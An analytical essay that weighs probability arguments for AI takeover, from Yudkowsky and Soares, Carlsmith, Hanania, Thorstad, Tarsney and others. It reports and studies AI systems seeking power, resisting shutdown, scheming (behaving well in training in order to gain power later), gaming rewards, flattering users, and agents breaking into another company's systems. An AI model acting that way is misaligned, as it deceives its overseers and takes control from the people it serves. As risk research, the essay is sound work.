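Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't list the steps of its argument, so Kelsey Piper reconstructs them in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. In her reading, the book argues at length that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. She finds that the book also relies on two premises it barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs before acting.

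Piper agrees with the book that a superintelligence could defeat us. She compares plans to contain one to the schemes of five-year-olds, who don't realise that their parents can text each other or that superglue on their hands will give them away. But the book left her as unsure as before whether developers can control an AI system's goals. Chatbots have threatened people and done other things their makers never intended, but they also answer "four" every time they are asked for two plus two, so training does make some behaviour reliable.

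Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about long-term goals. The people who disagree expect a much better version of ChatGPT, which would help cure cancer without wanting anything for itself. Few of them expect companies to build a hostile superintelligence and then outwit it. Piper replies that companies are already building agents that act on their own, and spending billions to improve them. She guesses that these companies will end up with systems that are superintelligent in some respects but not in general. She still thinks nobody should be trying to build a superintelligence.

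The premise about warning signs concerns when to act, and a takeover could happen whether or not it is true. This leaves four premises for the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. If that claim depends on all four, someone who wants to give it a probability of 95 percent needs to give each premise nearly 99 percent on average. Someone who gives only 60 percent to the premise that a superintelligence would want something fatal to us can't give all four together more than 60 percent. That would still be terrifying, but it is well below Soares's "above 95 percent".

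Carlsmith's total of 5 percent is also lower because it accounts for the chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070, while Yudkowsky and Soares say what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead describe four main ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research that would make them so. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals could keep them from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable the ones with dangerous goals.

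Humanity needs only one of these to work. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply together the chances of each one failing, assuming the ones before it have failed. The table shows some of their examples.

| | Barriers work | Ban works | Goals are safe | Detection works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Someone who mainly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
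| Someone who mainly trusts safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Two people who differ by 20 percentage points on each question can reach estimates of the chance of destruction that differ fivefold. If the moderate optimist raises each 50 percent to 60, her estimate falls from about 6 percent to 2.6 percent. If she lowers each to 40, it rises to 13 percent.

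Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of AI destroying us is significant, at least 5 percent, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. To keep her estimate under 5 percent, she must also be more than 75 percent sure that safe goals or detection would save us if such AI arrived anyway.

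They argue that each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. Progress might stall because language models run out of human data or can't learn to plan, but researchers would have a long time to get past such barriers. Even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if people put them in charge of the economy and weapons. A ban would have to last even though every country and company could gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with humans for resources or resist attempts to control them. Detection would have to keep working as the systems improved.

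They also say that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. But listing ways to survive a danger doesn't show that the danger is real. Someone could list four ways to survive a zombie plague, including that no such disease can exist, give each an even chance, and conclude that zombies have a 6 percent chance of destroying us. Giving each way of surviving a 50 percent chance is a substantial claim, and it needs reasons just as much as giving it 90 percent would.

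The time frame also matters. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They expect new capabilities to outpace safety methods occasionally, so that even small risks eventually add up to a large one. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of destruction would be about 4 percent by 2070 and 63 percent after a thousand years. But if the risk halved every decade as people learned to control AI, the total would never exceed about 2 percent.

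Their estimates cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, rather than takeover itself. They include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, even though that would not be a takeover. They leave out a future in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives, which would be a takeover if people had not agreed to it.

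One way of surviving can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should work on turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

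### Hanania's ten weak objections

Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, uses similar arithmetic to argue that the doomers are probably wrong. He supposes that there are ten objections to their argument and that each has only a 20 percent chance of being right. The doomers are right only if every objection is wrong, and the chance of that is

$$(1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11 percent. Ten weak objections can therefore add up to a strong case.

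He then lists eight actual objections, with probabilities that he says he made up:

- research will stagnate indefinitely (35%)
- we are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is (35%)
- alignment will turn out to be fairly trivial (30%)
- being much smarter than humans brings little extra advantage (25%)
- AI will seek power only if someone programs it to (25%)
- AI will simply be benevolent (10%)
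- AI will find it useful to negotiate with us and keep us around (10%)
- AI systems will keep one another in check (10%)

These leave the doomers with a 12 percent chance of being right.

Hanania is right that sceptics can have a good case without agreeing on one decisive objection. A doomer who shows that each objection is probably wrong hasn't shown that they are all wrong. But his calculation assumes that the objections are independent, so that finding one wrong doesn't make the others less likely to be right. Suppose instead that all ten objections, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, depend on a single idea, such as that intelligence isn't very powerful. They would then be right or wrong together, and the doomers' chance would be 80 percent. If few of them were ever right together, the doomers' chance could be zero. The answer could therefore be anywhere from zero to 80 percent,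 depending on how the objections are related.

Hanania admits that some of his eight objections overlap. He suspects that the objection about programming AI to seek power is part of the one about alignment being trivial, and he says that the objections about the nature of intelligence and about the advantage it brings are pretty close. If we count each pair as one objection and keep the higher of its two probabilities, the doomers' chance of being right rises from 12 percent to about 22 percent.

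His calculation also assumes that any one objection, if right, is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Indefinite stagnation probably would be enough. But he says that AI systems that keep one another in check could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. Even if being smarter brings little advantage, a huge number of AI systems might still defeat us. AI systems that found it useful to keep us around might still make all the important decisions, which would prevent extinction but not a takeover. Suppose each of the ten objections, if right, has only a 50 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. Each then has a 10 percent chance of saving us instead of 20 percent, and the chance that the doomers are right rises from 11 percent to 35 percent.

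Splitting up an objection doesn't make it more likely to be right, though Hanania expects the doomers' case to look worse if he spells out each way people might solve alignment. If he gives alignment a 30 percent chance of being trivial, the separate ways it could be trivial must also add up to 30 percent. If he lists ten ways and gives each an independent 10 percent chance because that sounds modest, he raises the total to 65 percent without having learned anything about alignment.

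One of his readers used the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. AI could kill us in many ways, the reader argued, and any one of them would be enough. If there are ten independent ways, each with a 20 percent probability, the chance of doom is 89 percent.

Hanania still thinks some people should work on the problem, because he estimates a 4 percent chance that AI will wipe us out and that we could prevent it.

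### When multiplying makes a danger look too small

Hanania's calculation gives the same result as a takeover argument with ten steps, each 80 percent likely. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, especially if she is reluctant to give any of them more than 80 percent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people often fail to do this. Suppose a new student must pass six exams. Half of new students are strong and have a 95 percent chance of passing each exam, and the other half are weak and have a 25 percent chance. Her chance of passing any one exam is 60 percent, and someone who multiplies six of these chances together gives her a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The true figure is 37 percent, because if she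 passes the first few exams, she is almost certainly a strong student and will probably pass the rest.

The steps towards a takeover may be related in the same way. Suppose AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage because companies ignored warnings. We would know that companies and governments were handling AI badly, so we should be less confident that they would stop the next disaster. Carlsmith tried to allow for this in his probabilities, but he warns that it is hard to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true.

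He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version's result. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

People make the opposite mistake when they judge a chain of events as a whole. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes an experiment in which people compared three bets. The first had an even chance of winning. The second paid if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. The third paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was only 10 percent red. Most people preferred the second bet, which was the least likely to win (48 percent), and liked the third least, though it was the most likely to win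 (52 percent).

If people think about AI in the same way, they will overestimate the chance of a detailed takeover story in which every step has to go right for the AI, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many safeguards fails.

Multiplying the steps of one story also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, even without strong incentives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two routes. In its model, a takeover can turn out well only if the AI is well aligned and people can still correct it. If each of the model's four probabilities is 50 percent, the probability of doom is 19 percent. Multiplying all four as steps in one chain would give 6 percent.

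Other routes don't require a dramatic seizure of power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes one in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political institutions until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats the gradual and permanent loss of human power as a separate case, and warns that a single multiplication of probabilities would obscure such differences. Anyone who adds these routes to Carlsmith's must say whether they are estimating the risk of takeover or of every kind of existential catastrophe.

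### How capable are AI systems in late 2026?

There is much more evidence now about whether APS systems are possible than when Carlsmith gave this premise 65 percent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut its figures for recent systems by up to a fifth, which still leaves a large increase. In May 2026 it estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

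The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither measure shows any sign of stagnation so far. Hanania put the chance of stagnation at 35 percent, though he was talking about the indefinite future.

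These measures don't test whether a system could take over the world. A system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would have about a one in a thousand chance of completing ten in a row if it could never fix a mistake. Real systems can fix some of their mistakes, so that estimate is too low, but a takeover would also involve opponents who react and mistakes the system couldn't undo. Nobody knows what score on Epoch's index, if any, would indicate that a system could take over.

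Forecasts of what comes next vary widely. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a stricter definition, requiring AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and if so, they expected it around 2050. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

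Taken at face value, the institute's experts put the chance at about 40 percent by 2050 and between 40 and 80 percent by 2070. Carlsmith's 65 percent fits within that range, but it would look far too low if Clark's forecast is right. The institute says recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Even conclusive evidence that APS systems will soon be possible would raise Carlsmith's total only from about 5 percent to 8 percent if his other figures stayed the same. Rapid progress could raise the total further by giving people less time to learn how to control the systems or to recover from mistakes.

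### Will people get more than one try?

People usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing how it fails and fixing it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence. In their view, engineers can test safety methods only while an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. The methods then have to work on the first try with a superintelligence that would succeed if it tried to kill us.

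Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Engineers do sometimes succeed in such conditions. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded in 1976, though a Soviet lander had crashed there five years earlier. But a misaligned superintelligence might try to outwit its engineers, a problem that Viking's engineers didn't face.

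Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. They object that most technologies develop gradually and ask why AI should jump from harmless to unstoppable. Their example is Microsoft, which is already too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when they can resist control in some situations but not others, and people can notice problems and correct them. They also cite OpenAI's language models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

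If AI systems ever become able to take over, one of them will be the first that can, even if progress is gradual. If that system did take over, people would not get another try. But they would already have had many tries with weaker systems, and the disagreement is about how much they would have learned from them.

A bank might test a new clerk's honesty by leaving £20 on the counter. If a dishonest clerk would take the money half the time, he would pass five tests in a row only once in 32 times, so a clerk who passes all five is much less likely to be dishonest. But if a dishonest clerk would wait until he has the keys to the vault, he will pass every test, and the bank will learn nothing. Raising the sums slowly helps only if dishonest clerks sometimes steal before they get the keys.

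Barnett and colleagues' examples don't settle whether AI systems would be like the patient clerk. Microsoft consists of people who can resign, talk to the police or go to prison, so it is easier to restrain than an AI system that can copy itself. OpenAI fixed faults that its users could see, and its models were too weak to gain much by hiding them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment unsolved.

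Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to the point about gradual progress is not much better. They say that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adult dragons would roast everyone. This assumes that nobody could change the dragons' character while they were small, which is the point in dispute. Kraus adds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to win. In the book's fictional takeover, the developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI system might be behind a terrible plague. A world that had already dealt with several smaller AI disasters would probably be more suspicious.

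Carlsmith's report supports both sides. He thought people might see increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and still contain them. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban some systems altogether. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith also described how correction could fail. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because acting too early would get it caught. Safer methods might be expensive, so careful companies might fall behind reckless ones. AI progress might also be too fast for people to correct problems in time.

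METR's measurements show why the speed of AI progress matters. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of task that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. Suppose researchers need a year to understand and fix a failure. By the time the fix was ready, the best systems could complete tasks about three times as long if the doubling time were seven months, or eight times as long if it were four. AI systems would still pass through all of Barnett and colleagues' intermediate stages, but people would have less time to learn from each one.

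The dispute makes a large difference to Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who expects people to correct nearly every failure in time might lower his 40 percent for a permanent loss of power to 5 percent, bringing the total down to about 0.6 percent. Someone who thinks correction would always fail by then would raise it to 100 percent, for a total of about 13 percent. To approach Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, that second person would also have to be almost certain that developers will fail to build systems that don't seek power against their wishes.

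## Why would a trained AI system seek power that its makers did not intend?

No company is trying to build an AI system that takes over the world. People who think one might anyway usually rely on two claims: that training gives systems goals their makers didn't choose, and that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power. A critic can accept one and reject the other, because a system might pursue a strange goal harmlessly, and power might still help a system achieve exactly the goal its makers chose.

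### How training shapes a network

A language model is a neural network, a huge formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless. 3Blue1Brown, a website that explains mathematics, describes an untrained network for reading handwritten digits that responds to a picture of a 3 with "a mess". Developers choose a measure of how wrong the output is. A program then works out whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the error, and moves the parameter in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent, the usual method of updating. indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* describes the repeated cycle of predicting, measuring the error and updating. Language models first learn to predict text in this way, and companies then train them further to produce answers that people or automatic checks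 rate highly.

At no point does anyone write a goal into the network. A tiny invented network shows why this matters. It rates answers using two facts, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false, and its output is

$$a \times (\text{the answer is correct}) + b \times (\text{the answer looks correct}).$$

Suppose a network scores an answer by adding $a$ if it is correct and $b$ if it looks correct. The developers want it to output 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. In all their training examples, the correct answers look correct and the wrong ones look wrong, so the network makes no errors as long as $a + b = 1$. Gradient descent always changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, because the two properties always occur together. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If $a$ starts at −0.3 and $b$ at 0.9, they end at −0.1 and 1.1. Both networks score the training examples perfectly,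 but the second relies on looks and would approve a wrong answer that looks right, giving it 1.1.

The developers can fix this by adding an example that looks correct but is wrong, and marking it 0. The only perfect network then has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. But if the example fools the person marking it, she will mark it 1, and training will push the network towards $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. To get the intended result, the developers therefore have to find the cases where the intended goal differs from the alternatives and mark them correctly.

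### Squirrels and sperm banks

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in roughly this way, and think that evolution already has. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how squirrels came to hoard nuts. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide food were more likely to survive the winter, so the instinct spread. A squirrel that understood winter and planned for it might do better, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive long before they could have evolved one. Similarly, a taste for sugar once led our ancestors to nutritious food, and now it leads us to junk food. Hoarding and sweetness are proxies, or stand-ins, for what natural selection favoured, and a proxy can stop leading to the real thing when circumstances change.

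They think gradient descent also strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Their example is flattery. People rated flattering answers highly, so chatbots seem to have ended up with something like a drive to flatter, which can seriously harm a user who is losing touch with reality.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is human reproduction. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...* points out that sperm banks let men have hundreds of children, yet hardly anyone queues up to donate. They also ran an online poll offering people a million children around the world, each carrying one of their chromosomes. Only 51 percent would pay a dollar for this, and 30 percent would pay $10,000. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

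The analogy with human evolution shows that a process which selects only for results can produce an intelligent creature that cares about other things. It can't show how often this happens, because humans are the only example.

### Does training have more control than evolution?

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution was a much cruder method than gradient descent. It could only select genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. They compare evolution to someone who designs a learning program and then leaves it to learn on its own, in which case odd habits would be no surprise. Pope similarly argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns dies with it, whereas AI companies use their computing power to train one big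 model directly.

Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better comparison. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent, unlike evolution, works on every parameter directly, and they suspect this matters. It makes evolution weaker evidence for their view, because people might succeed with a precise method where a crude one failed. But precision doesn't help when the training examples are ambiguous. In the tiny network, gradient descent had complete control of both parameters and could still produce a network that responded only to looks.

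The moneylending example is also less reassuring than it seems. S.K., a commenter on the essay, objects that condemning extramarital sex has not stopped people from having it. Medieval merchants knew that the Church forbade usury, but some had learned to avoid only lending that looked like usury, and disguised interest as profit on currency exchange. Still, the merchants' values were related to what their parents had taught them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce values that have nothing to do with what the AI was taught.

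*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* offers a comparison that lies between these two. Nobody directs natural selection, but dog breeders have a purpose, and they look at the puppies and change their plans. They have produced many friendly dogs, which is some reason for optimism. They have also produced pugs, which often struggle to breathe because breeders selected them for flat faces. Breeders tend to get what they check for. Unlike a dog, though, a sufficiently capable AI system might understand what its developers are checking for.

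### Can we count the possible goals?

People who expect an AI catastrophe sometimes argue that unintended goals are likely simply because there are so many of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives the general form of this argument, which is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of all possible goals, so a superintelligence will probably have one that isn't.

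Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is a system that behaves well in training to gain power later. It could want paperclips, staples or happiness and would score well in each case, so there are many more possible schemers than systems that honestly try to do what their trainers want. The strict version assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the systems that score well, and concludes that it will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is only a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously.

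Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has to sort cases described by ten yes-or-no facts into two groups. There are 1,024 possible cases, and it trains on 1,000 of them. There are $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, ways to sort the remaining 24, and all of them fit the training examples perfectly. If training were equally likely to produce any of these, the network would do no better on new cases than a coin toss. Real networks usually do much better, so training must strongly favour some solutions over others.

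This refutes the strict version. Whether an AI system ends up with a bad goal depends on which goals training favours, and we can't find that out by counting possible goals. But researchers learned that networks handle new cases well by testing them on new cases, and nobody can safely test how a system behaves once it is able to take over.

Barnett and colleagues make a similar objection using the example of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. She could have many possible motives, including poisoning everyone, and one could say that most of them aren't generous, but we still eat the cookies. This is a good answer to the argument that counts possible motives. However, we eat the cookies because we have known a lot of coworkers and almost none were poisoners, and we have no such experience with superintelligences.

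In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary situations. If they are right, ordinary helpfulness has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind about which kind of system we have. It would be poor evidence of safety without being evidence of danger.

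### Why might a robot avoid being switched off?

An unintended goal leads to a takeover only if the system has reason to take power to achieve it. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to supply this reason, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people often slide between weaker and stronger versions of it. On the weakest version, power would help an agent achieve most goals. On a stronger version, many intelligent agents would also probably pursue power. On the strongest, they would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control. The weakest version doesn't imply the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

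A hypothetical household robot illustrates how goals and power are connected. Its owner tells it to switch off for the night, but if it stays on, it can clean the kitchen or weed the garden. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes, and switching off comes first in only two. If every ranking were equally likely, the robot would have a two in three chance of preferring to stay on. With nine possible jobs, the chance would be 90 percent. Staying on is the likelier preference because it allows more outcomes that the robot might rank first, even if the robot isn't afraid of being off.

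Now suppose that if the robot disobeys, there is a 30 percent chance that its owner notices and scraps it. The table shows how much each of four robots values the possible outcomes. All of them value being scrapped at 0.

| Robot | Off | Kitchen | Garden | If staying on is safe | If staying on is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Stays on | Stays on (0.7 against 0) |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | Stays on | Stays on (0.7 against 0.1) |
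| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Stays on | Switches off (0.7 against 0.8) |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Switches off | Switches off (0.42 against 1) |

Robot C would like to clean the kitchen, but it cares nearly as much about doing what it was told, so a moderate risk would deter it. Three of the four robots would keep their options open if doing so carried no risk, but only two would take a risk to do it. A takeover would presumably be far riskier than staying up late to do the weeding.

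### What Tarsney proves about power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards. He draws the agent's values at random, in a way that favours no outcome and excludes only the case where it values all outcomes equally.

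He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of "lotteries", which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. One lottery is cleaning the kitchen with a 30 percent risk of being sent to the scrapyard. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is a weakly convergent goal if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to choose it.

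If the robot could stay on and still switch itself off later, it would have every option it had before, plus some new ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose such a position. The choice isn't certain, because an agent like robot D has no use for the extra options and doesn't care either way. But if the new options would let the agent do a little better whatever it wanted, a random agent will choose the position with probability 1. He suggests that money, energy and computing power can come close to providing such options.

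The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney admits that his first proofs are fairly elementary, but they imply that an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will also accept some risk to get it, as robots A and B did.

Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney extends his results to some of these choices by comparing only how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about from each position, ignoring which outcomes they are. But he also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every choice and still predict what a random agent will do.

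Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first, because it is then sure to avoid the outcome it hates, while the second would leave a one in six chance of getting it. An agent that cares about just one outcome will choose the second, because it prefers a half chance of getting that outcome to a third. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so we have to know something about their goals to predict what they will choose.

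This limit matters less if an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power could do no better by its own standards, and almost absolute power would be almost as attractive. Most agents that could get such power would be tempted to seek it, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it meant giving up a great deal. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to it, Tarsney thinks we might learn rather little from convergence. His results therefore give much stronger support to the fear of a superintelligence that could gain such power than to the fear of weaker systems.

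They also assume we know so little about an AI system's goals that we can treat them as drawn at random. No company chooses a system's values that way. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real systems' goals will be anything like random. He adds that they might be benign or include a dislike of power.

### Thorstad's case against the strong version

Thorstad examines two defences of the claim that many AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power, and argues that neither establishes it.

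One defence is that people will soon deploy misaligned systems, meaning systems with unintended goals, and that these systems would seek power at humanity's expense. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument works only if the systems care far too little about whether they disempower people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everyone's freedom.

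Doomers have examples of training going badly wrong. Researchers rewarded one program for having few dry tomatoes in sight, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand much better what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because someone told it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

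The answer is good evidence that future systems won't misunderstand instructions as crudely as Russell's does. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, because a fraudster can also pass an ethics exam. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. But Thorstad is right that small failures don't show that larger ones will follow, so the case for fearing a takeover still needs an argument that the misalignment will be severe enough to cause one.

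The other defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power of a position as, roughly, the value of the best outcome an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If we draw each outcome's value uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, the better of two 0.67, and the best of ten 0.91. Turner and colleagues prove that positions with more options have more power in this sense, for most ways of rearranging an agent's values among the outcomes. An agent that is switched off has only one option, so under most of these arrangements the agent will avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

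Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as wanting to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales may also resist shutdown. The theorem would support the strong claim if an agent could stay on only by disempowering everyone, but Turner and colleagues don't show that this is the case.

He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland offered our robot ten activities and the house still offered two jobs, the robot would prefer Dreamland on ten of every twelve rankings. So either we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting options is a poor way to predict what they will do.

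Counting options is clearly the problem, and it also undermines the two in three chance that the robot would prefer to stay on. A better reason to expect it to stay on is that, if it wants a tidy garden, it can't pull up weeds while it is switched off or counting sheep. This reason depends on the system having goals in the outside world rather than on counting options, and companies are deliberately building agents to get things done in the world.

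Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging a system's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he nearly became that person. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would favour crime, but he would be no more dangerous. Belrose and Pope made the same point about counting goals. In both cases, whether a system would seek power depends on how training forms its values, which neither Turner's model nor Tarsney's describes.

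### How much power-seeking does a takeover need?

The best reply to Thorstad is that the takeover argument can succeed without the strong version. Tarsney, answering a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper, remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways, and that can justify precautions even if most will not.

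Suppose companies build 20 powerful systems, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to take over. The chance that at least one is willing is then 64 percent, though on average only one would be. If all 20 come from similar training, they may all be willing or all be unwilling, and the chance could be as low as 5 percent. A single willing system would also have to overcome the other 19, unless they did not intervene.

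Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, some friends order a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could get his choice only if the others couldn't stop him. An AI system whose goals conflict with ours would likewise have a reason to weaken us, which may or may not outweigh the risks and any scruples it has.

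An AI system's attitude to risk could matter as much as its goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that even a misaligned one would prefer a modest, guaranteed payment to a gamble on a takeover. Suppose a system wants paperclips, and people offer it a million if it cooperates. Attempting a takeover would give it a 10 percent chance of getting $10^{20}$ and would otherwise leave it with one. If it wants the highest average number of paperclips, it will attempt the takeover. If it values each tenfold increase equally, the offer is worth 6 to it and the gamble is worth $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, so it will take the offer. But it will gamble if its chance of success rises above 30 percent, so the offer would have to improve as the system became more capable. The system would also have to trust people to keep their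 promise, and developers would have to succeed in making it risk-averse, which is hard to guarantee if training often produces unintended results.

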